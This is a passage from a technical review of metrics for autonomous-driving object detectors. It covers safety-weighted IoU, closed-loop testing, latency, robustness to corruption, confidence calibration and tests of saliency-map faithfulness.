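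USC has a practical limit too. Once a box meets both constraints, the score cannot improve, so it gives no guidance on how to make a good box better. For training, the team therefore developed a graded measure, which Liao, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *EC-IoU* (2024). Ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) gives each point of the labelled object a weight of

w = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

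so points nearer to the ego vehicle count more, and a larger α strengthens the effect. With G for the labelled box and P for the predicted one, the measure is

EC-IoU = weighted area of the overlap / (weighted area of G + area of P outside G)

For example, the predicted box for a narrow object 4 m long, with its near end 8 m ahead, could be off by 1 m in either direction.

| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 |
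|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, published in April 2026, added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the ego vehicle's path. The results below are averages over ten training runs. A collision here means the planned path would have hit an object in a nuScenes recording.

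| Training | NDS | EC-IoU | Planned collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 42.46% | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 43.15% | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 43.25% | 0.078% |

Planned collisions fell by 30% while NDS also fell, so anyone choosing by NDS would have picked the version with the most collisions. But the absolute change is small. If the percentages refer to the 6,019 labelled moments of the validation set, planned collisions fell from about seven per evaluation to about five. The paper doesn't report how much the ten runs varied.

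Safety-weighted training does not have to reduce accuracy. Retraining two ordinary detectors, PETR and PGD, in this way improved their standard scores as well. PETR's NDS rose from 52.07 to 52.52 and its NDS-USC from 64.10 to 64.79.

### Wide and narrow fields

Schreier's and Liao's results can both be true, even though the first seems to support the standard scores and the second seems to refute them. The strength of a correlation depends on how much the detectors differ. Half of Schreier's detectors had received only half the training, and the eight designs varied too. When detectors differ this much, the worse ones miss many objects of every kind, including those the vehicle then hits, so almost any sensible score will correlate with collisions.

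Liao's detectors were much more alike. The five versions of PGD retrained with the safety-oriented loss averaged an NDS of 50.88, and the five retrained with the ordinary loss averaged 50.68. Their average mAUSC differed by almost 3 points, so the placement of the boxes is a likely reason for differences in collisions.

A standard formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a score has a correlation r with collisions across a wide field, and a narrower field has only a fraction u of the original spread in scores. If the relation is linear and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation in the narrower field is

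r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For r = 0.907 and u = 1/4, the correlation drops to 0.47. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern among the better nuScenes detectors, with a fall from 0.93 to 0.47, but they compared two scores with each other rather than with collisions.

By this reasoning, AP and NDS are suitable for discarding weak detectors, but a one-point lead is not a reliable basis for choosing between two strong ones. In the SparseDrive result, for example, a change in where the errors fall can easily outweigh 0.97 points of NDS. The evidence is also too limited to justify making the final choice by NDS-USC, because its correlation of 0.925 comes from one car park, one braking rule and mostly one detector, in a test created by the metric's own designers. No study has yet compared AP, NDS, PKL and NDS-USC on the same strong detectors with several planners.

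Even a high correlation does not show how many collisions a better score would prevent. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* forecasts this number for an intersection where vehicles also receive data from roadside sensors. It starts from an estimated 5.48 collisions a year, assumes a correlation of −0.8, guided by the car-park test, and predicts that a gain of 7.5 points in a detection score would reduce collisions to 2.67 a year. The calculation also requires a figure for how much collision counts differ between detectors. The paper uses the square root of 5.48, which describes how much the count at one intersection would vary by chance from year to year. This figure has no connection to the quality of a detector, yet the forecast depends directly on it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

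### Traffic that does not react

The SparseDrive collision rate came from open-loop testing, so the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle planned to do. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such results predict closed-loop driving, where other vehicles react. It collects published scores for whole driving systems, not detectors, whose planners were tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores four-second plans against recorded traffic, while Bench2Drive lets planners drive 220 short routes among reacting vehicles in the CARLA simulator.

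The oldest open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, was of little use. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A negative value is the right direction for an error measure, but with so few systems it could easily be chance. NAVSIM's own score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It is calculated as

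PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

where NC is for avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time-to-collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route.

Here too the agreement depends on including weak systems. Among the five systems with the highest PDMS, the rank correlation falls to 0.60, though five are too few for the exact figure to be reliable. The collision component NC had a correlation of only 0.45, against 0.83 for progress. Collisions still matter, but seven of the eight systems had NC values between 97.8 and 98.6, which leaves little difference to rank, and the closed-loop score itself depends on how much of the route a system completes.

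SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, but it came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues blame its cautious driving, for which Bench2Drive can deduct points. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress than two of the systems that beat it and, according to the paper, the scoring rules used for this comparison report slow driving separately.

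A more general problem is that recorded traffic doesn't react to the car being tested. A sharp lane change can look safe because the other car keeps to its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. *iPad* (2025) found that, across 20 saved versions of one driving model, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests that the replayed traffic caused this mismatch.

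Small errors also add up in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues call a snowball effect. Recorded drives cannot show this build-up. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses almost nothing over four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and then run out of time. Perception errors can build up in the same way. If a detector places a car slightly too far away, the ego vehicle brakes a little late, which leaves it closer to the car with less room to correct the mistake.

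### When one network perceives and plans

In a modular vehicle, a detection score measures the quality of the object list the planner receives. SparseDrive and the similar network UniAD also produce an object list, but they plan from their internal representation of the scene. The list can be correct even when the planned path doesn't account for the objects on it. The internal representation can also hold some information about an object missing from the list. The EC-IoU experiment shows that detection and planning are still connected, since changing how the network learned to detect objects also changed the paths it planned.

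The newest evidence comes from *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026), which tested SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulation that rebuilds nuScenes scenes in photographic detail and puts another vehicle in the ego vehicle's way. The researchers then retrained the part that predicts motion and plans the path, using 100 artificial near-collisions mixed with ordinary drives, and left the object detector unchanged.

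| | SparseDrive, original | SparseDrive, planning retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives: distance from the human path after 3 seconds | 0.95 m | 1.62 m |
| Recorded drives: planned collisions at 3 seconds | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| NeuroNCAP: threatening vehicle detected, 5 to 35 m away | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| NeuroNCAP: runs that ended in a collision | 52.7% | 28.2% |

The original network almost never planned a collision on recorded drives, yet it crashed in more than half of the dangerous simulated drives, usually after detecting the vehicle it hit. Retraining the planning part nearly halved the simulated collisions but worsened both measures from recorded drives. The detection rate rose slightly even though the detector had not changed, probably because the vehicle now drove differently and saw the threat from other positions.

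The figure of 28.2% is somewhat too favourable, because Theocharous and colleagues used NeuroNCAP both to choose which version of the model to test and to measure the final result. They chose the version saved after the second of five rounds of training because it did best in closed loop. The threats were all vehicles, so the test does not cover pedestrians. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a detector that found more than nine in ten of the threats clearly wasn't the main cause of so many crashes.

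UniAD responded differently to the same kind of training. In an open-loop test on 20 artificial near-collisions it had not seen before, its planned collisions at three seconds fell from 9.64% to 3.63%. In NeuroNCAP, where the network was driving, its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The open-loop result alone would have greatly overstated the gain in safety.

Liao's safety-weighted version of SparseDrive has not yet had such a test. Its lower collision rate on recorded drives is a good reason to try it in NeuroNCAP, but doesn't establish how it would perform there. Detection scores would still help diagnose crashes in that test. If the network crashes into vehicles it had not detected, engineers should work on perception. If it had detected them in time and located them correctly, further training of the detector is unlikely to help.

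## Stress tests of timing, weather and stated confidence

Many factors affect a simulated drive at once, so it can be hard to tell why one detector leads to more crashes than another. Stress tests change one condition, such as fog density, and measure how much performance drops. Related tests measure properties that AP and NDS do not, including how late an output arrives and whether a detector's stated confidence is justified.

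### Scoring an output when it arrives

Ordinary benchmarks ignore computing time, so *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed streaming accuracy, which compares the output with the world at the moment the vehicle would use it. The test plays a video in real time and, at each new frame, scores the detector's latest finished output against that frame's labels, using any ordinary metric such as AP.

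Suppose a detector needs 0.7 seconds per image. Each output is 0.7 seconds old when it arrives, and it stays in use for another 0.7 seconds until the next one replaces it. A car crossing at 10 m/s is therefore 7 to 14 m away from where the detector places it.

Li and colleagues labelled Argoverse videos at 30 frames a second and obtained these results:

| Set-up | Time per image | AP |
|---|---|---|
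| Accurate detector (HTC), ordinary scoring | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on small images, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector on larger images, with motion forecasts | 93 ms | 17.8 |
| Best result with unlimited graphics processors (simulated) | – | 20.3 |

A detector of intermediate speed and accuracy did best, because the more accurate one was too slow and the faster one too inaccurate. Forecasting helped by moving each bounding box to where the object was expected to be at the time of scoring. It also made a slower, more accurate detector worth using.

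The fall from 38.0 to 6.2 came from running a slow detector on a graphics card from 2017. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) reports only small gaps for detectors that finish before the next frame arrives. A streaming score therefore applies to a detector on a particular computer. This makes public rankings harder but suits a manufacturer that has already chosen its hardware. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the method to 3D detection on nuScenes.

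### Delays in complete driving systems

*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured latency in Apollo and Autoware, two widely used open-source driving systems. When Apollo replayed a sample of nuScenes drives, its lidar detection took 116 ms on average, compared with 8 ms for camera detection and 4 ms for combining the two. The lidar delivered a scan every 50 ms, and Apollo discards scans it has no time to process, so it lost 52.7% of them. Autoware's detection took 128 ms in a simulator.

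Perception systems take longer to process busy scenes. A straight line fitted to the Apollo measurements gives a latency of about 109 ms for ten detected objects and 132 ms for forty. To test this effect, Pham and colleagues added copies of existing objects to nuScenes scans. The extra objects raised the average latency of CenterPoint, the type of detector Autoware uses, by 11.5 ms, but barely affected the PointPillars detector used in Apollo. PointPillars was more sensitive to stray lidar points beside objects, which raised its latency by as much as 6.2 ms.

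The effect on driving was much larger in one simulated test. Autoware had to drive 60 m and change lanes, and it did so in 30 seconds. After the team added four vehicles in the adjacent lane, the car stopped and never moved again, even though it could have changed lanes safely. Detection accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of scans that took more than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%. Pham and colleagues explain that when scans were dropped, the tracker lost objects and then treated them as new ones with no history, which led to poor path predictions and constant replanning. Uber's software in Tempe also discarded an object's history, though for a different reason.

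Latency may not be the whole explanation. Autoware's tracker drops an object only after more than a second without a detection, which is at least ten scans at the usual rate of ten a second. If 23% of scans were slow at random, ten in a row would be slow less than once in a million tries, so either the slow scans came in clusters or something else made the tracker lose the objects. Running the same traffic on a faster computer would help settle this, because the car should then complete the lane change if latency was the cause.

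Faster detection is possible. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) ran a lidar detector in a research vehicle. It averaged 24.4 ms per scan, and 99% of scans took no more than 28.8 ms. The researchers used a newer graphics card and a smaller lidar grid, and these times cover only the neural network's computation.

### A common test for the computers

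Manufacturers also need to compare the chips and software that run detectors. The industry groups MLCommons and the Autonomous Vehicle Computing Consortium developed a public benchmark for this purpose, which Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, describe. Everyone runs the same three models:

| Task | Model | Accuracy to retain | Images per second in the fixed-rate test |
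|---|---|---|---|
| 3D object detection | BEVFormer-tiny | 99% | 12 |
| 2D object detection | SSD | 99.9% | 15 |
| Labelling every pixel | DeepLabv3+ | 99.9% | 15 |

The accuracy targets are set relative to the same model run at full numerical precision. Chip makers often speed up a model by rounding its numbers to fewer bits, and the targets limit how much accuracy they can lose by doing so. The benchmark reports the 99.9th percentile of latency, the time within which the system finishes 999 of every 1,000 inputs. At 12 inputs a second, about one input every 83 seconds can still take longer. The percentile doesn't measure how much longer, or whether several slow inputs come in a row.

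The benchmark measures accuracy and latency in separate runs, so it does not measure how accurate an output still is when it arrives. A chip could also meet the 99% target even if it lost accuracy mostly on distant pedestrians. Shojaei and colleagues plan to add measures for difficult and rare objects, and for errors that cluster in time.

The first round, in July 2025, received only nine submissions from two organisations. Just one used the fixed-rate test, which supplies images more like a camera does. The alternative sends each input as soon as the system finishes the last one. None of the systems had met the formal safety requirements for production vehicles.

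### Late and flickering detections

Even on a fast computer, a detector responds late if it needs several frames of an object before reporting it. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, tested the effect of such a delay by deleting the first five detections of every object from a detector's output. The deletions affected only about 3.5% of all labelled boxes, so mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 2.4 m in the extra time.

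Their average delay (AD) allows for the fact that a detector can respond sooner if it tolerates more false alarms. At each of six false-alarm levels, D is the mean number of frames before the first detection. With p̄ for the average of 1 / (D + 1) over the six levels,

AD = 1 / p̄ − 1

Mao and colleagues also found that combining several frames raised mAP from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because confidence in a new object built up gradually. Choosing by mAP would therefore have favoured the slower detector. The tests used general videos, including ones of birds and dogs, so the exact delays do not apply to road traffic. AD also counts every delay above 30 frames as 30, which understates the longest delays. At one common confidence threshold, 10% of the objects each took the basic detector more than 100 frames to find.

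Detections can also flicker after the detector has found the object. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, measure this with a Stability Index (SI), which compares the errors for the same object in two consecutive frames:

SI = C × (L + E + H) / 3

C measures how stable the confidence is, and L, E and H measure how stable the box's location, size and heading are. Each is 1 if the only changes come from the object's true motion.

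A parked car 4.5 m long might have a reported box that is 15 cm too far forward in one frame and 15 cm too far back in the next. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.94 with the label, so both count as good detections under AP. But at ten frames a second, the 30 cm jump makes the parked car appear to move at 3 m/s. L falls to 0.88 while E and H stay at 1. If the confidence also drops by a third of its usual range, C is 0.67 and SI is 0.64.

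On the Waymo dataset, Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between SI and either mAP or MOTA. By training CenterPoint to make consistent errors across frames, they raised its SI for vehicles from 80.5 to 86.0 out of 100. A detector that always places a car 1 m too far away would get a perfect location score, so SI is useful only alongside an accuracy score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measures flip rate, the share of consecutive observations in which a system changes its label for the same traffic sign. It gives the same warning about this measure, since a system that always gives a sign the same wrong label has a flip rate of zero.

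### Weather and sensor faults

Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, altered the nuScenes validation data in ten ways, each at three severities:

| Corruption | Sensors | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness (noise setting, lower is worse) | Camera | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Added brightness | Camera | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Missing camera images | Camera | 20% | 40% | 60% |
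| Lidar points removed | Lidar | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Lidar beams left, out of 32 | Lidar | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Frozen frames, so that sensors disagree in time | Both | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Sensors out of alignment | Both | 1° in 20% of cases | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |
| Motion blur (size of the jitter) | Both | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Fog (visibility) | Both | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | Both | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |

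A detector's resistance is its NDS on the corrupted data divided by its NDS on the original data. Relative resistance (RRA) compares it with a baseline detector, BEVFusion, for each corruption c:

RRA = (sum of the detector's NDS over the three severities / the same sum for BEVFusion) − 1

With lidar beams removed, for example, the detector CMT averaged an NDS of 57.3 and BEVFusion averaged 48.3. CMT's relative resistance is therefore 18.6%, the percentage by which its score exceeds BEVFusion's. The overall score is the mean relative resistance over all ten corruptions.

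All five detectors in the 2024 test combined cameras with lidar, but fog affected them very differently. CMT kept 81% of its NDS and DeepInteraction 58%. Added brightness lowered the five detectors' NDS by between 1% and 6%. The brightness test leaves the lidar data unchanged, however, so this result offers little reassurance about camera-only cars like the Teslas that crashed in sun glare.

CMT had the best overall score, 7.161%. Its designers had trained it with masking, which hides all cameras or the lidar from the network at random so that it learns to work with either. In May 2026, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues trained six detectors with and without masking to isolate its effect:

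| Detector | Relative resistance, without → with masking (%) | NDS on original data, without → with masking |
|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.932 → 7.161 | 0.719 → 0.729 |
| SparseFusion | 3.033 → 4.997 | 0.732 → 0.733 |
| IS-Fusion | 0.756 → 2.708 | 0.725 → 0.737 |
| DeepInteraction | −7.221 → −1.249 | 0.691 → 0.706 |
| TransFusion | −1.718 → −1.953 | 0.708 → 0.705 |
| BEVFusion (baseline) | 0 → −5.526 | 0.714 → 0.687 |

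Without masking, CMT falls behind SparseFusion, so its lead in 2024 came largely from its training. But masking made BEVFusion clearly worse and TransFusion slightly worse, so it isn't a general remedy. BEVFusion may respond differently from CMT because it merges the two sensors' features into a single grid, whereas CMT keeps them separate for longer.

A detector's relative resistance also rises when it is more accurate in good conditions. With masking, IS-Fusion's NDS is 3.2% above the baseline's on the original data but only 2.7% above it on corrupted data, so it is more accurate than BEVFusion but not more robust. Masking lowered BEVFusion's NDS on the original data by 3.8%, which accounts for most of its 5.5% drop. CMT's NDS on the original data rose by only 1.4%, which does not account for most of its gain.

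Synthetic corruption has a clear advantage over real bad weather because everything else stays the same. If a detector misses a car in simulated fog that it found in the original recording, the fog caused the miss. Real recordings of fog and snow exist, but Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues point out that they are expensive to collect and label, cover limited conditions, and often use different sensors from nuScenes. A lower score on real recordings could therefore come from the sensors or the streets instead of the weather.

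The tests add simulated snow to data from dry-weather drives, so traffic doesn't slow down, pedestrians don't put up hoods or umbrellas, and no slush builds up on the lens. Neither MultiCorrupt study checks whether the detectors would rank the same way in real fog or snow. The overall score also gives ten different problems equal weight, although a vehicle in Phoenix will encounter glare far more often than snow. These tests are good for finding weaknesses, such as DeepInteraction's in fog, but they cannot predict how often a vehicle will fail in winter.

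### Whether stated confidence is justified

A planner may brake hard for an object reported with a confidence of 0.9 and wait for more evidence at 0.5. This makes sense only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measure this with the Detection Expected Calibration Error (D-ECE). They sort the reported boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence s with its precision π:

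D-ECE = Σ w × |s − π|

where w is the bin's share of all boxes. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes that fall into two bins.

| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. Engineers can correct it after training by changing every confidence of 0.90 to 0.75 and every 0.50 to 0.55. The boxes keep their positions and their order of confidence, so AP does not change.

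The May 2026 study adjusted CMT's confidence scores with a smooth two-parameter curve. This cut the calibration error (D-ECE) from 11.6% to 1.0%, while mAP stayed at 0.703 and NDS at 0.729. Two detectors with identical benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how reliable their confidence scores are for a planner.

A low D-ECE does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. If the detector in the example gave every box a confidence of 0.67, its error would be zero, because 67 of the 100 boxes are correct. But the planner could no longer use the scores to separate the more reliable boxes from the less reliable ones. Errors can also cancel out within a bin if a detector is overconfident at night and underconfident by day.

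### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

The correction for CMT was fitted on 30% of the nuScenes validation data and tested on the rest, so the conditions were similar. *Query2Uncertainty* tests two corrections under changed conditions. One is a standard correction fitted separately for each class, and the other is a new one that also takes into account how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those from training. The table gives D-ECE in per cent, averaged over several confidence thresholds, so the values are not directly comparable with those for CMT.

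| Detector and test data | Uncorrected | Standard correction | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, original data | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, MultiCorrupt | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lidar, original data | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lidar, MultiCorrupt | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Camera, fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Calibration holds only partly under new conditions. With the standard correction, corrupted data more than doubled the calibration error for cameras and nearly quadrupled it for lidar, although the error was still much lower than without correction. The new method helped noticeably in the move to Singapore but made little difference in simulated bad weather.

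Detectors can also estimate the uncertainty in an object's position, which a planner could use to set how much room to leave. These estimates also got worse on corrupted data. With the standard correction, the lidar detector's calibration error for position rose from 1.5% to 5.3%, and the new method limited the rise to 4.0%.

Calibration cannot help with an object that the detector doesn't report, because there is no box to attach a confidence to. This is a particular risk with things missing from the training data, such as a mattress on the road. The benchmark *WayPOP* (2026) inserts objects into Waymo recordings to test whether systems can find and track things outside their known classes. When the recording car moves, the inserted objects' lidar points shift roughly as consistently as those of real stationary objects. The benchmark doesn't yet cover moving objects, such as an animal running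 into the road, because all the inserted objects are stationary.

Another approach is to monitor the detector while it runs and raise an alarm when it is probably failing. *TRIM* (2026) does this by analysing activity inside the detector's neural network over several frames. Its strongest version catches half of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 24%. Catching 95% of them raises the false-alarm rate to 76%, and catching 99% raises it above 90%, so a car that slowed down or called for help at every alarm would hardly be able to drive.

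## Testing whether an explanation is true to the detector

Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't show which parts of the sensor data led to a detection. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the stripes of a crosswalk. It could find them reliably in most recordings but miss someone who crosses elsewhere. An engineer who knew the detector relied on the stripes could collect better training data before that happened.

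An explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the image or lidar scan that is meant to mark the parts a detection depended on. The algorithm that produces the map can be wrong, so researchers distinguish a map's faithfulness, how accurately it shows what the detector relied on, from its plausibility, how right it looks to a person. A map that highlights the pedestrian and leaves out the crosswalk looks right, but it is misleading if the detector relied on the crosswalk.

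### Hiding parts of the image at random

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which needs only a detector's inputs and outputs. To explain one detection, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, it takes these steps:

1. Generate several thousand random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16 cells, in which every cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. The method then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, and shifts it by a random amount.
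2. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result, keeping even the boxes with low confidence.
3. Compare these boxes with the original detection and record the highest similarity for each mask.
4. Add up all the masks, weighting each by its similarity.

The similarity of two detections is

s = IoU × C × O

C measures how closely the class probabilities agree, and O is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object. The method omits O for detectors that don't produce this estimate. A mask that hides only sky might leave a box with values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, so s is 0.77. A mask that hides the pedestrian's head might leave 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, so s is 0.13. The head is visible only under the first mask, which has the higher score, so it gains more weight in the sum. Over thousands of masks, the areas that the detection depends on gain the most weight.

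With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Its grid is also coarse for driving scenes. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each cell measures 120 by 68 pixels, so a distant pedestrian 30 pixels tall can fit inside a single cell, and the map cannot separate the head from the legs. A finer grid would help, but it needs more masks.

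### Reading the map from inside the network

Gradient methods are faster because they calculate how much a detection's score would change if part of the input changed slightly. Grad-CAM does this for an intermediate layer of the network. It averages the gradient across each of the layer's feature maps, then adds up the maps using these averages as weights. Averaging discards location, so in a street with five pedestrians, Grad-CAM tends to highlight all five whichever one the engineer asks about. A later method, ODAM, keeps the gradient at each location and can explain a single detection. EigenCAM uses only activations and shows the dominant pattern of activity in a layer, regardless of which detection needs explaining.

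Maps can also be made from the attention weights in transformer detectors. These detectors use a set of queries, each of which gathers information about one possible object from across the image or scan. The attention weights determine how much a query takes from each position. The network already calculates these weights, so turning them into a map takes little extra computation. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) combines the weights from several layers into one map per object. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, this added 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 seconds for ODAM and 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE.

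Lidar scans consist of scattered points, so image methods need changes before they work on them. OccAM adapts D-RISE by removing random subsets of points. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FFAM*, instead used the detector's internal features, which describe small cubes of space called voxels. Their method approximates the table of features F as a product of two tables without negative numbers:

F ≈ H × W

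W contains 64 recurring patterns, such as wheels or the front of a car, and H records how strongly each voxel shows each pattern. Adding up a voxel's values in H gives its importance for the whole scene. FFAM multiplies this importance by the gradient for the chosen object and spreads the result over the nearby lidar points. On KITTI, the averaged maps highlighted the four corners of cars and the heads and shoulders of pedestrians.

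### Removing and restoring the evidence

The most common tests of faithfulness change the input according to the map. For a deletion curve, the tester removes regions of the image in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the detector's response after each step. If the detection depended on the highlighted regions, the response falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores regions in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better.

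In this invented example, the response is the IoU multiplied by the confidence, and the image of a pedestrian has only four regions.

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: head, legs, kerb, sky | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Map B: sky, head, legs, kerb | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

Map B does worse because removing the sky doesn't change the detector's response. If the head alone restores a response of 0.5, and the head and legs together restore 0.8, the insertion areas are 0.63 for map A and 0.43 for map B. Map A then does better on both tests.

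They do not always agree. Liu, Li and colleagues obtained these areas for the lidar detector CenterPoint on Waymo data:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FFAM | 0.095 | 0.897 |
| ODAM | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.332 | 0.805 |
| OccAM | 0.562 | 0.871 |

FFAM ranks first on both deletion and insertion, but OccAM ranks last on deletion and second on insertion. Xiang and colleagues also found that rankings differed between the two metrics, using the detector Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. Their method did better than D-RISE on insertion for the class score (0.235 against 0.171) but worse on deletion (0.156 against 0.142).

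Redundant evidence can cause such disagreements. Suppose a detector can recognise a cyclist from either the rider or the bicycle. A map that marks only the rider scores well on insertion, because the rider alone restores the detection, but badly on deletion, because the bicycle still supports the detection once the rider is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argues that testers must justify their choice of criterion by the purpose of the explanation. Its case study is about credit decisions, but the advice also applies to perception. An engineer who wants to know whether a detector still works when a parked car hides the bicycle should give more weight to insertion, which tests what is sufficient for a detection.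 One who wants to find everything the detector relies on should give more weight to deletion.

The choice of which response to measure can also favour a method. Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE by measuring deletion and insertion with the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps. Even so, D-RISE was only slightly better than a plain gradient map on deletion area (0.044 against 0.046), though its lead on insertion was much clearer (0.562 against 0.456).

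### Looking right and being right

The pointing game is a simpler test that counts a hit if the map's highest value lies on the labelled object. D-RISE scored 97% on COCO when any point inside the labelled box counted as a hit, compared with 73% for the gradient map and 52% for Grad-CAM.

The pointing game measures plausibility more than faithfulness. A program that marked the centre of every predicted box would score close to 100% without using anything about how the detector works. If a detector does rely on a crosswalk, a faithful map may mark the stripes and be counted as a miss. The test also considers only the highest point in the map. On KITTI, OccAM scored 95% in the pointing game although only 2% of its total saliency lay inside the labelled boxes.

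Maps can look as sensible for wrong detections as for correct ones. When Liu, Li and colleagues averaged FFAM's maps for false positives, the results resembled those for real objects. A map that highlights a head and shoulders therefore doesn't confirm that a person is there.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, compared saliency maps with human attention. They tracked the eyes of 49 people searching 160 driving images for vehicles, and of 27 people searching another 160. They treated the combined gaze maps as explanations of two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. In most insertion tests, the gaze maps were more faithful than the gradient maps, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The gaze maps also did better on deletion for YOLOv5s. For image classifiers, which assign one label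 to a whole picture, Grad-CAM was more faithful than human gaze.

The researchers infer that people and object detectors use similar features and that gradient methods fail to capture them. But gaze maps may also do well simply because they are smooth. The researchers also trained a method with eight adjustable parameters to make gradient maps more like human gaze. For YOLOv5s, this raised the insertion area from 0.010 to 0.084, and the method's blurring step alone raised it to 0.081. The original maps may therefore have scored poorly largely because they were too fragmented for the test.

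Similarity to human gaze also does not identify which images have the more faithful maps. Its correlation with the insertion score was 0.09 for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for YOLOv5s, and its correlation with the deletion score was indistinguishable from zero. An engineer who approves maps because they look sensible would learn very little about their faithfulness.

### Scrambled networks and planted clues

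A more basic check is whether a map depends at all on what the detector has learned. In a parameter randomisation test, the tester replaces the detector's trained weights with random numbers and makes the map again. If the map stays much the same, it probably reflects edges in the image or the structure of the network. In a data randomisation test, the tester trains a second detector on random labels and compares its maps with the original detector's.

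D-RISE passed the parameter test, because its maps became unintelligible when Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the weights. The results for gradient methods are mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) inspected maps for 15 detections to score four of these methods on three detectors, with a maximum score of 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
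|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

For Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted when all the weights were random. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a failure. In one place it reports that every method passed because the maps changed in some respects, but elsewhere it concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passed both tests. The data test covered only SSD, on sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed it.

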